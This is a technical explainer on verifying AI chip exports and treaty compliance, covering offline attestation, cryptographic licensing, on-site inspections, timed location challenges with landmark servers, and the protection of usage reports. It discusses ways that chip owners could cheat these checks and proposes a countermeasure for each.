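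A site that can receive broadcasts but must not send anything can still use a beacon. The upper limit on a report's date is the day an inspector collects it. If collection happens once a year, the owner can have the chip sign January's report in December, and the beacon number in it will still be correct.

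## How can a verifier check reports while offline?

An inspector at a site with no outside connection has to judge its reports using the data on a laptop. A verifier has a similar problem if it can reach the chip but not the chip maker's server, or if another authority checks the same chips and keeps its records to itself. Under offline licensing, it is the chip that has to judge, without help, whether a message from a regulator is genuine and new. Each situation calls for different data in advance:

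| Situation | What to store beforehand | What goes out of date | How long that is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier cannot reach the chip | Each chip's last counter value and hash, and unused nonces for the next visit | The reports already collected | Hours or days for location, longer for usage totals |
| The verifier cannot reach the maker's service | Certificates, revocation lists and expected firmware values | Revocation lists and firmware values | Commonly 30 days in Intel's system |
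| Several verifiers do not share records | Each verifier's own nonces and last counter values | Knowledge of what the others have accepted | Until they next compare records |
| The chip must check a message | The regulator's public key, and either the last licence number or an open nonce | The public key, if someone steals the matching private key | Until the regulator can replace the key |

An unused nonce doesn't go out of date, but it becomes useless once the owner has seen it. A revocation list, which names the certificates the maker has withdrawn, can go out of date at any time after the verifier downloads it. If the maker withdraws a chip's certificate the next day, the verifier will keep accepting that chip. Expected firmware values, the hashes of the versions a verifier accepts, can also go out of date. The verifier may then accept a version the maker has since found to be flawed,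 or reject an honest owner who has installed the latest one.

### Intel's stored verification data

Intel lets customers check evidence from its processors without contacting Intel each time. The system covers Intel's trusted execution environments, not AI chips, but a verifier of AI chips would need the same kinds of data. Intel says it supports local checking because some customers' networks cannot reach internet services while they are running, and some customers don't want to leave trust decisions to a third party. Both reasons might apply to a treaty partner.

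Intel calls the stored data "collateral". It includes a certificate for each processor's signing key, revocation lists, and a record of which security versions are up to date. A server at the customer's site holds a copy. Intel's *Cache Fill Modes* describes three ways to fill it. In LAZY mode, the server fetches missing data from Intel whenever someone needs it. In REQ mode, it fetches everything when the customer registers a machine and afterwards uses only its own copy. In OFFLINE mode, it never contacts Intel, and the administrator does the following, according to Intel's *Cache Management Flows*:

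1. The administrator collects identifying data from the machines and saves it to a file.
2. The administrator carries the file to a computer with an internet connection, which fetches the collateral from Intel.
3. The administrator carries the collateral back and loads it into the local server.

The processors' certificates last a long time, but the revocation lists and version data commonly expire after 30 days, so someone has to make this trip about once a month.

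Even an administrator who updates collateral on time can be using old information, because Intel usually publishes new collateral six to eight weeks after it discloses a security flaw. Customers can request it as early as the day of disclosure. If a site fetches the ordinary collateral just before the eight weeks are up and uses it for the full 30 days, it will accept unpatched machines until 56 + 30 = 86 days after the disclosure. If it always requests the early version, the limit is 30 days.

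Intel presents such delays as a useful grace period in which customers can install updates before their machines fail the check. A verifier can also extend this period, because Intel's checking software warns that collateral has expired but lets the calling program ignore the warning. Intel also lets users of its online service limit the age of a machine's security status. In chip monitoring, the regulator should set these limits, since an owner with a flawed or revoked chip would want them to be as long as possible.

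The verifier should also check that any collateral the owner supplies is current. Old collateral still carries a valid signature from the maker, so the owner could replay a revocation list from before the maker withdrew the chip's certificate. An expiry date limits this if the verifier has a trustworthy clock, and a version number helps even without one. *QuotePolicy*, part of the Oasis blockchain network's software, lets an operator set a maximum age in days and a minimum version number for the collateral, and rejects any that falls outside these limits.

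### Passports and background checks without a network

Suppose a customs officer at a port with no network connection must decide whether to let a chip through. In the background-check model, the officer needs an answer from the verifier, so an outage stops the check. In the passport model, the officer can check the chip's stored approval using only the verifier's public key. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as a possible failure of the passport model, but this affects only chips that need a new approval.

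A background check can work offline if the officer's computer also acts as the verifier, as in Intel's local checking. That computer then needs certificates, revocation lists and firmware values from every maker whose chips pass through the port. With a passport, it needs none of these, because the verifier has already converted each maker's evidence into a result in a common form.

The disadvantage of the passport is that two delays add up. If an approval is valid for seven days and the verifier based it on a revocation list that was 30 days old, the officer may be relying on information from 37 days ago. The officer can't tell this from the approval's issue date, so the approval should also state the date of the data it was based on.

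### One report for two verifiers

Suppose the owner has promised two governments to keep a separate chip idle for each of them, and the governments don't share records. Chip 4471 does no work for a week and signs report 14, which contains the current epoch marker and an unchanged usage total. The owner sends the report to both governments. Each finds a valid signature, a current marker and a report number one higher than the last it accepted. Both therefore accept the report and count the same idle chip toward the owner's promise to them.

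Naming the verifier in the report stops the owner from forwarding it to a second government, which will reject a report addressed to the first. But the owner can ask the chip for another report addressed to the second government, and that report will be just as true. Nonces don't prevent this either. *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (Tschofenig, 2026) allows for a device that needs nonces from several verifiers, and in this case each government would receive a new report about the same idle chip.

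*Separate counters* for each verifier prevent gaps in the numbering when a chip reports to more than one government. If the chip uses one counter for everyone, the first government may receive reports 14, 16 and 18 and the second 15, 17 and 19. Both will ask an honest owner to explain the gaps. With separate counters, each series is complete, but neither government can tell that the chip also reports to someone else. The chip could sign two numbers in each report, one from that verifier's counter and one from a counter for all its reports. Each government could then detect missing reports in its own series and still tell that the chip makes other reports.

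*Later reconciliation* exposes the double promise when the governments compare which chips each has counted as idle in which weeks and find chip 4471 on both lists. They do not need to exchange usage data or the reports. If they compare lists every three months, the owner can profit for up to three months before the governments notice. Of the three remedies, only this one detects the second promise directly, so the other two are best used to make the comparison easier.

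Governments in regular contact could divide the work instead. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working draft, describes a lead verifier that checks whether evidence is fresh, sends parts of it to specialised verifiers and combines their results. The lead verifier has to send the nonce or other freshness value with the evidence, so that nobody can substitute an old result. The draft assumes that the verifiers are connected and fully trust each other, but rival governments lack that trust.

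### Offline licensing: the chip checks the regulator

A regulator that cannot reach a chip can still limit how much it computes, if the chip stops working without a licence. Here a licence is a signed file that the chip reads, not an export approval. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each licence contains a device number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip handles it as follows:

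1. It checks that the device number is its own.
2. It checks that the licence number is higher than that of any licence it has used.
3. It checks that the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative.
4. It verifies the signature with the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
5. It records the licence number in secure memory and adds the allowance to its meter.
6. It subtracts clock cycles as it runs. At zero it stops, and does no more work until it finds another valid licence.

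Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in about 6.8 days. The chip doesn't need to know the date, so a licence has no expiry date. If the owner switches the chip off for a year, its unused licences will still work afterwards. A regulator that stops issuing licences can therefore predict how many more cycles a chip will run, but not when it will stop.

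The comparison in step 2 must require the new number to be larger than the last one used, as Petrie specifies. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any licence number lower than the last one used. Implemented literally, that rule would let the owner reuse the latest licence indefinitely, because its number is equal to the last one used, not lower.

The record of used licences needs the same protection against rollback as a report counter. Petrie suggests using spare one-time fuses, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, each licence must cover about 18 days for the chip to run for five years. Longer licences use fewer fuses, but they let the chip run longer after the regulator has decided to stop it.

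If the chip has no secure memory to spare, Petrie proposes that it generate a request with random data each time it starts, which reverses the roles in the nonce exchange. The owner sends the request to the regulator, the regulator signs it, and the chip accepts only an answer to that request.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this exchange into the hardware. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as routing data. Each block generates its own 128-bit nonce and accepts only a licence for that nonce. Its allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls with each operation. The block doesn't need to save anything when it loses power, so the owner has no saved allowance to roll back. Checking a signature takes only the public key, so the blocks also hold no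 secret that the owner could extract. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100's area.

Some blocks could use a counter stored in one-time fuses instead of a random number, in case the generator is faulty. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 fuses per block. But burning a fuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable that voltage. The block should therefore confirm that the fuse has burned before raising the allowance, or the owner could reuse the licence.

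Neither design needs a network. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests delivering licences on physical media and having people handle the renewals. For chips without a connection, Petrie's 2024 design lets the owner collect the device numbers and email them to the regulator. The hardware design has to export more data, about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and Petrie notes that owners of isolated data centres may worry that other data could leave with the nonces.

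### How licensing can fail

In both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off, so a power cut harms honest owners. With the firmware design, the owner can load another licence from storage. With random nonces, the licences on hand are useless after a restart because the chip will issue new nonces. An isolated site would then stand idle until someone carried the nonces out and the licences back in. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop the chips at once, but this doesn't help with a power cut.

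A dishonest owner can stockpile licences and keep using a chip after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that before granting more licences, the regulator demand a signed report that the chip has used its previous ones. An old report does not help the owner, because a chip cannot sign that it has used licence 14 until it has. With random nonces, saved licences stop working at the next restart. But the owner can load several in a row while the chip is on, so the regulator still has to limit how many it issues.

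Theft of the regulator's private key is worse, since the thief can produce licences for every chip. To make this harder, each licence could require signatures from several regulators, or from some share of them, such as two thirds. In Petrie's earlier design, a firmware update can replace the public key after a theft, if the owner installs it. In the hardware design, the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can change it after manufacture. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage to one batch.

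The owner may also avoid the licence check. Older firmware has no licence check, so the chip must not load it. One flawed version with a valid signature can be enough to bypass the check, because a chip that never updates can run it indefinitely. An owner might instead tamper with the meter so that it misses clock cycles. Petrie recommends comparing several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree.

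### Inspecting an isolated site with 10,000 chips

Suppose a site lets no messages in or out. An inspector visited on 1 June and returns on 31 August, 91 days later. Between the visits, each chip has signed 13 numbered weekly reports, which the owner has stored.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that, before the inspection, the company submit an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the names and credentials of the staff who will attend. The inspector's laptop also holds each chip's identifier, public key, last report number and last hash, which take up 2 megabytes at 200 bytes per chip. It also has the latest revocation list and firmware values, downloaded that morning. The inspector needs the individual public keys because the maker's certificate alone would let any genuine chip of the same make stand in for a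 missing one.

The inspector's laptop generates a 32-byte nonce on the spot for each of the 10,000 chips and sends them all over the site's internal network, 320 kilobytes in total.

Each chip returns a signed answer with its current report number, usage total and firmware hash. The owner hands over the 130,000 weekly reports. At 500 bytes each, the answers and reports come to 70 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A laptop that checks 5,000 signatures a second can verify them all in 28 seconds. The laptop also checks each chip's hash chain from the June visit to the new answer to detect withheld or replaced reports.

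The inspector then has to confirm that the answers come from the machines in the room. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already shipped. A replica can't answer a challenge itself, but the owner could relay the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere. The inspector should therefore unplug a random sample of servers from the network, connect the laptop directly to each one and send another nonce.

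If 100 of the 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. At two minutes per chip, checking the sample takes ten hours. Ansari considers physical inspection possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Broken chips are harder to deal with because they can't sign anything, so the inspector can't tell them from replicas. The inspector could seal them and send them to the maker for examination. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that authorities ask owners at short notice to return chips, which would deter an owner from declaring missing chips broken.

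Back at the office, the inspector repeats the checks with the newest revocation list and compares the chip identifiers with other authorities' records. The inspectorate should keep all the signed reports so that it can reopen the August result if, for example, the maker finds out in October that someone stole a chip's key in July. The inspector also loads the last report numbers and hashes onto the laptop for the next visit.

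### Between two visits

The visit shows that the chips' keys answered on 31 August and that the sampled chips were in the building, but not where any chip was on 15 July. The owner could have shipped chips abroad on 2 June and brought them back on 30 August. The weekly reports don't rule this out, because the owner could have stockpiled all 13.

If the meters report correctly, the usage totals show how much the chips computed over the whole period, but the inspector sees these totals too late to intervene. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 11.6 days. In 91 days they could perform almost eight times as many.

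Licences would limit how much a missing chip can compute. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second for 91 days uses 1.34 × 10¹⁶ clock cycles. The inspector could leave each chip one licence for that many cycles and withhold the next from any chip that has disappeared. But a chip that leaves the site the day after the visit could still work abroad for the rest of the quarter, and an honest owner could lose almost all of a licence in one power cut. Issuing fourteen licences of 10¹⁵ cycles per quarter instead would reduce the loss to less than a week's use, but would use up 100 fuses in under two years, whereas one licence per quarter would use 20 fuses in five years.

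Cameras and guarded exits can cover the time between visits without relying on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides monitor everything that enters and leaves a data centre, and that inspectors install their own cameras inside, aimed at the chips. It says ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough to control the exits, and estimates that joint monitoring of the exits could be ready in less than two years. These measures could show that nobody removed a chip, but not what the chips computed.

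*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further by requiring states to accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage, which could include having inspectors present in person. If the treaty's technical body decided that the available methods couldn't rule out prohibited work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method would continuously confirm that they stayed off.

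## Why must a location challenge be timed?

Cameras and inspectors can confirm which building a chip is in, but a distant regulator has only the chip's messages. A nonce shows that an answer is new, but it doesn't rule out a relay. If the chip is in Shanghai, a computer at the approved address in Singapore can forward the challenge to it and send back its signed answer.

The detour takes at least 25 milliseconds (ms), however, because Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore and no signal can make the return trip faster. A 30-second deadline is short enough to date a report but too long to reveal this delay. The regulator has to time the answer to within a few milliseconds, or within a fraction of a millisecond near a border. It does this from a landmark, a trusted server at a known place.

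### From delay to distance

The landmark notes on its own clock when it sends the nonce and when the answer arrives. Call the difference *T*, and call the time the chip spends preparing its answer *p*. The signal has the remaining time, *T* − *p*, to cover the distance *d* to the chip twice. If it can't travel faster than *v*, then

2*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*), so *d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) ÷ 2

Suppose the round trip takes 4 ms after subtracting *p*. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 600 km away. Light covers only about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so the limit drops to 400 km if the signal travels entirely through fibre.

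The safe assumption is that the chip is within 600 km. Most internet traffic goes through fibre, but an owner could send the signal most of the way by radio or laser, which is faster, and a chip 550 km away would then appear to be within 400 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed timing checks for AI chips. It uses the fibre speed in its calculations, but notes that only the speed of light in a vacuum is physically impossible to beat.

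The bound holds even if the signal takes an indirect route or travels faster in one direction than the other. A detour adds travel time, so the chip must be closer than the maximum distance set by the bound.

An owner can delay an answer, which raises *T* and makes the chip look farther from the landmark, but can't bring *T* below the signal's true travel time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore calls travel time one-sided evidence. A quick answer shows that the chip is near the landmark. A slow answer could come from a chip abroad or from a nearby one with a slow connection, so a regulator should treat it as a missing proof of location and ask again.

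### The price of misjudging the signing time

The landmark can measure the round-trip time *T* but not the processing time *p*, so it has to subtract an estimate of *p*. If the estimate is too high, the chip can be farther away than the landmark calculates. Each extra millisecond allows another 150 km, half the distance light covers in that time, because the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose the landmark allows 3 ms for signing and measures a total of 7 ms. It calculates a maximum distance of (7 − 3) × 150 = 600 km. But if the owner has made the chip sign in 1 ms, the true maximum is (7 − 1) × 150 = 900 km. To be safe, the landmark should subtract only the shortest time in which any chip of that model could sign. It could also subtract nothing, but an honest chip that needs 3 ms would then appear up to 450 km farther away than it is.

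The longer a chip takes to answer, the more distance its owner can hide by speeding up the answer. Tee and Happel's fingerprint test, for example, takes 2.9 seconds and runs inside the timed window. An owner who sped it up by 1 per cent would gain 29 ms, enough to move the chip 4,350 km farther away.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum avoided the problem in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, published in 1994, by taking the signature out of the timed window. Applied to a chip, their method works like this:

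1. The chip draws *k* secret random bits, *m*₁ to *m*ₖ. It sends a hash of them together with another random number, which commits it to the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends a random bit *a*₁ and starts its timer. The chip immediately returns *a*₁ ⊕ *m*₁, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The verifier stops its timer.
3. They repeat this for all *k* bits.
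4. The chip reveals its secret bits and the random number, and signs a record of the whole exchange. The verifier checks everything and calculates the distance from the longest of the *k* times.

A simple circuit can compare two bits within nanoseconds, and each nanosecond of delay adds only 15 cm to the distance estimate. The signature in step 4 can be slow because the timing has ended by then.

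To relay this exchange, the computer in Singapore would have to answer each bit before a reply could arrive from Shanghai. It could guess the bit, send the guess to the chip in advance, learn *m*₁ from the reply, and use *m*₁ to answer the verifier's real bit in time. But the chip would later sign the guess. If any guess was wrong, the signed record would not match what the verifier sent. With 20 bits, the chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in a million.

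Internet messages travel in packets, so a landmark could send 256 bits in one packet and time a single exchange. The chip would still need a fast path to the network and circuits or firmware that answer before signing. An unsigned design, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, notes that most AI chips can't run such a protocol themselves and depend on the server's main processor to carry the messages. Any time this processor takes is part of *p*, and the owner controls the processor.

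### The landmark protocol

In the IAPS proposal, the chip contacts several landmarks when its owner installs it. Each landmark checks the chip's signature, times the exchange and calculates the chip's maximum distance, which puts the chip inside a circle around that landmark. The chip must be where all the circles overlap. A regulator can compare this area with a register of where each chip should be, or check that no part of the area lies in a forbidden country.

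IAPS illustrates the method with real internet delays. A company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message takes 4.665 ms one way, so at fibre speed (200 km per ms) the chip is within 4.665 × 200 = 933 km of Osaka. This rules out China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 ms, and the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka. The regulator then can't rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

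The Tokyo result depends on the fibre speed. At the vacuum speed, 4.665 ms corresponds to 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. The honest chip would therefore fail the stricter test unless the regulator also had a landmark in Tokyo.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, which lists no author, describes the practical steps. Owners first have to let the timing messages through their firewalls, which normally block them. The chip connects to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to others near the claimed location. Each of these times about 20 exchanges with the chip and keeps the shortest result. The landmarks then sign their distance estimates and combine them.

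The landmarks also test each other to learn how delay relates to distance on local networks. From the results they draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95 per cent of the results fall below it. The curve gives much smaller circles than a limit based on the speed of light. But in the other 5 per cent of tests, the landmarks were farther apart than the curve allows, so a chip on an unusually fast connection, which its owner can buy, could pass from outside its permitted area.

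*CPV*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, addresses a similar problem for websites that need to know where a visitor is, for example to regulate online gambling. Client Presence Verification tests a claimed location instead of searching for an unknown one. Three verifiers form a triangle around the claimed place, and the visitor's device forms another triangle with each pair of verifiers. The areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the first if the device is inside it, and to more if the device is outside. The method estimates distances from network delays, and it estimates the delay in each direction separately because halving the round trip can give a misleading distance. Testing a claim is also useful for AI chips, because the regulator already knows from the export approval where the chip ought to be.

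### What the trials measured

Developers have shown that an Nvidia H100 can take part in a timed exchange. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used Google Cloud Run servers, which are commercially available, so a landmark network may not need its own machines. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September 2026, still call the prototype "rudimentary". Neither account gives the prototype's delays or error rates, so we can't tell from them how often a chip in its declared location would fail the challenge.

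In a study published in June 2026, Alpay and Alpay rented AI chips from cloud providers and tested whether network delays were consistent with the advertised locations. For two of the chips, they used RIPE Atlas, a network of volunteer-hosted measurement devices around the world.

| Rented chip | Devices that measured it | Distance limit from the nearest device | Agreement with the claimed site | Distant decoy sites ruled out |
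|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 169 | 79 km | within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km | 11 of 11 |

The B200's limit is calculated from a round trip of 0.79 ms at fibre speed. At vacuum speed, the limit would be about 119 km. In another test, which used only 30 landmarks to locate a server in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik, which is about 3,700 km from Sofia. The density of landmarks matters more than the number of chips or the quality of the mathematics.

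One of the 169 devices reported an answer in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible over the distance from its registered location. That location was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded the result because it contradicted the other 168. Someone would need to verify the positions of landmarks used for export control, since an error in a landmark's recorded position would misplace its circle.

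The trial has a larger weakness for chip monitoring. The measurement devices timed replies from an open network port on the host computer, not signed answers from the AI chip. Alpay and Alpay separately recorded a hardware fingerprint of the chip, and argue that this defeats relays because another chip could not reproduce it. But a computer at the advertised site could answer the timed messages itself and forward the fingerprint test to a chip abroad. Hashing the two results into one certificate shows that nobody altered them afterwards, but not that they came from the same place. Preventing this relay requires the timed answer itself to depend on a secret in the chip.

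The owners in these tests also had no reason to cheat. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a tougher trial, in which a government-funded institute will attack the company's system and publish the results, including failures. One target is to detect when someone moves a chip without permission. This is the company's own account, but a test plan it cannot review in advance would make the results more convincing.

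### False alarms

An honest chip fails the check if its answers are too slow to rule out a forbidden place. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS estimates that the vacuum-speed test might fail for more than half of honest chips. It calls these failures false negatives because the test does not confirm a true location.

Messages take longer than the distance requires mainly because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. In 356 ms, a signal in fibre could travel 35,600 km and back. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so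 this measurement rules out no location.

One quick answer is enough to pass, so repeating the exchange makes temporary delays less likely to fail an honest chip. Suppose congestion makes 70 per cent of its answers too slow. If attempts are independent, 20 in a row will all be too slow only 0.08 per cent of the time (0.7²⁰). Extra attempts don't help a dishonest owner, because a chip in Shanghai cannot answer a landmark in Singapore in under 25 ms however often it tries. The landmark can therefore allow many attempts, provided it sends a new nonce each time and has not overestimated the signing time.

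Repetition doesn't help if every message takes the same detour. In that case the regulator needs a closer landmark or a more direct connection. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing results over hours or days and consulting the internet provider before anyone accuses an owner. That is sensible, but an owner who has moved a chip could bring it back in that time, so the regulator should keep the early failed results and ask for an explanation of any sudden improvement.

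### How an owner can bend the estimate

Added delay can't shrink a circle, but it can mislead a system that estimates a chip's exact position. If the system converts delay directly into distance, an owner who delays only the answers to western landmarks makes the chip appear farther east. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system that uses past measurements to calculate how likely each location is, then chooses the best match for all the landmarks. This handles ordinary congestion better, but an owner who knows the usual delays could try to imitate them. Using each delay only as an upper limit on distance avoids the problem.

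Delaying every answer equally makes all the circles larger, which enlarges the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that this area could grow to cover the whole globe, which would alert the regulator. Smaller delays are less conspicuous. If a chip that should be in Gdansk, Poland, is in Kaliningrad, Russia, about 100 km away, the area only has to include both cities. A fixed time limit for passing is therefore better than judging whether the area looks suspiciously large.

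An owner can also shorten delays by leasing *dark fibre*, unused cable that would carry only the owner's traffic and avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS roughly estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. With that line, a chip in Kaliningrad could respond within a time limit based on ordinary internet delays, but not within one based on the speed of light.

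Taking over a landmark is more effective, because the attacker can then make it report any response time. IAPS cites a test in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. If one quick answer is enough to pass, an attacker needs only one corrupt landmark near the approved site. The regulator could require quick answers to two landmarks run by different operators, and keep its landmarks out of countries whose governments might seize them.

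### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver is hard to rely on for locating a chip because satellite signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre and are cheap to fake. IAPS cites a demonstration in which the equipment cost about $200. A receiver does seem simpler than a timed challenge, and it can be accurate to a few metres, whereas delays over the internet typically locate a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres.

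Galileo, the European satellite system, now authenticates its messages. Each satellite sends a code computed with a secret key and publishes the key about 30 seconds later so that receivers can check the code. Once the key is public, anyone can use it to forge a message, so the receiver has to know the approximate time to reject messages that arrive after their key was published. If the owner can set the chip's clock back by a few minutes, the chip will accept messages that the owner forged with published keys.

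A Roughtime exchange could set the clock to within about 13 seconds, which is enough to detect keys that are already public but not to prevent a relay. A receiver calculates its position from small differences in when the signals from several satellites arrive. If the owner records all the signals with one antenna in Singapore and rebroadcasts them to the chip in Shanghai, every signal arrives late by the same amount, so the differences stay the same and the receiver calculates the antenna's position. The authentication codes are valid because the messages are genuine.

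The rebroadcast makes the receiver's time late by at least the travel time from Singapore to Shanghai, about 13 ms. The chip could detect this delay only if it had another trustworthy clock accurate to a few milliseconds. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which lists no author, suggests Galileo's authenticated signals as a supplement for data centres near borders. These signals would stop a cheap forgery, but the regulator would still need a timed exchange to stop a relay.

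### What an isolated site can show

A site without an outside connection cannot reach distant landmarks, but a trusted device can be brought to the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant security hardware for AI chips, notes that a landmark very close to a chip can measure the chip's location very precisely. The landmark could be another chip with the same security hardware.

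The precision of the distance limit depends on how precisely the landmark's operator knows the time the chip takes to compute its response. Even if an inspector's laptop is two metres from the chip, an uncertainty of 0.1 ms in the signing time means the inspector can conclude only that the chip is within about 15 km. The inspector could not rule out a hidden cable leading to a chip in the next town. With Brands and Chaum's rapid exchange and an uncertainty of 100 nanoseconds, the limit would be about 15 metres.

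Either way, the exchange shows only that the chip was near the trusted device at that moment. To cover the time between visits, inspectors could leave a sealed landmark at the site to challenge every chip each hour and store the results. An owner would then have less than an hour to move a chip, use it elsewhere and bring it back. But if the owner loaded the landmark onto a lorry with the chips, the delays would stay the same. The inspectors would have to fix the landmark to the building and make sure it would record any attempt to move it.

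*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which a chip can measure its own distance from a landmark and sign only a statement that it is in a permitted area. The chip can also delay its answers so that they are just quick enough to confirm the region. This may suit a treaty partner that wants to limit what it reveals.

### Borders, routes and coverage

Critics doubt that response delays can distinguish places on either side of a border. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to answer a landmark in the permitted city to rule out its being in a city in another country. The distances are IAPS's approximate figures, and the times exclude signing time.

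| Permitted city | City to rule out | Distance | Longest round trip at vacuum speed | Longest round trip at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 0.67 ms | 1 ms |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 4 ms | 6 ms |

Even the fastest answer in Alpay and Alpay's trial, at 0.79 ms, would be too slow for a landmark in Gdansk to rule out that a chip was in Kaliningrad, assuming signals could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Chip 4471 is approved for only one data centre in Singapore, and a strait little more than a kilometre wide separates Singapore from Malaysia. No internet landmark could confirm that the chip had stayed on the Singapore side. A landmark inside the data centre might, if the chip could answer without a variable delay for signing.

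Supporters reply that export control usually poses an easier problem, such as ruling out mainland China. Sanya, China's southernmost large city, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip of less than 13 ms to a Singapore landmark would rule out the mainland even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. This argument is convincing for most of South-East Asia, but not for South Korea or Poland's border with Russia, where regulators would need closely spaced landmarks or physical inspections.

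Network delays can make a landmark across the street appear to be thousands of kilometres away. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that some countries' internet providers send domestic traffic through foreign exchanges, and that private networks inside large cloud companies can add delay. The proposed remedy is to put landmarks in data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers. This can work for large clusters, since there are few of them and their owners can arrange a better route. It is harder for small owners in countries with few providers, who would fail the check because of routing they can't control.

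Estimates of the number of landmarks needed have grown. IAPS originally expected several dozen at most to be enough for export control. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher total would be small compared with the value of the chips. The unsigned design cites one study that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and another that did similarly well in the United States with 450. Both regions have good networks, so the results may not carry over to the places where smuggling is most likely.

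Industry groups also argue that nobody has tested the method at scale. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represents technology companies, asked the US Congress for a full review of the method's feasibility before requiring it. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for such a requirement, replies that nobody can test the method worldwide until companies deploy it. It points to the H100 prototypes and to Nvidia's statement that software for checking location is technically feasible. This evidence answers the claim that the method can't work, but it doesn't show how often the method would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips. A regulator could collect the timings for several months before penalizing failed checks, to find out which sites need another landmark.

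Better coverage won't reveal a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. A register of expected installation dates would let the regulator notice that a chip was missing, but without a response delay to measure, the regulator could not work out where the chip had gone.

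## How are usage totals protected against omission and double counting?

A regulator can receive thousands of fresh, genuine usage reports and still get the wrong total, because the owner can leave out some chips or count the same work twice. What the chips report partly determines which of these tricks works.

### Interval reports and lifetime totals

A chip can report how many operations it has performed since its last report or since manufacture. Suppose a new chip performs 1, 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁰ operations in its first four weeks. Its interval reports give 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its lifetime totals are 1, 3, 6 and 10. The table shows what a verifier would calculate, in units of 10²⁰, if it checked only the signatures.

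| What the owner does | Sum of interval reports | Latest lifetime total |
|---|---|---|
| Submits all four reports | 10 | 10 |
| Withholds week 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Replays week 1 in place of week 4 | 7 | 1, although it was 6 a week earlier |
| Replays week 3 in place of week 4 | 9 | 6, as if the chip had been idle |
| Submits week 4 twice | 14 | 10 |

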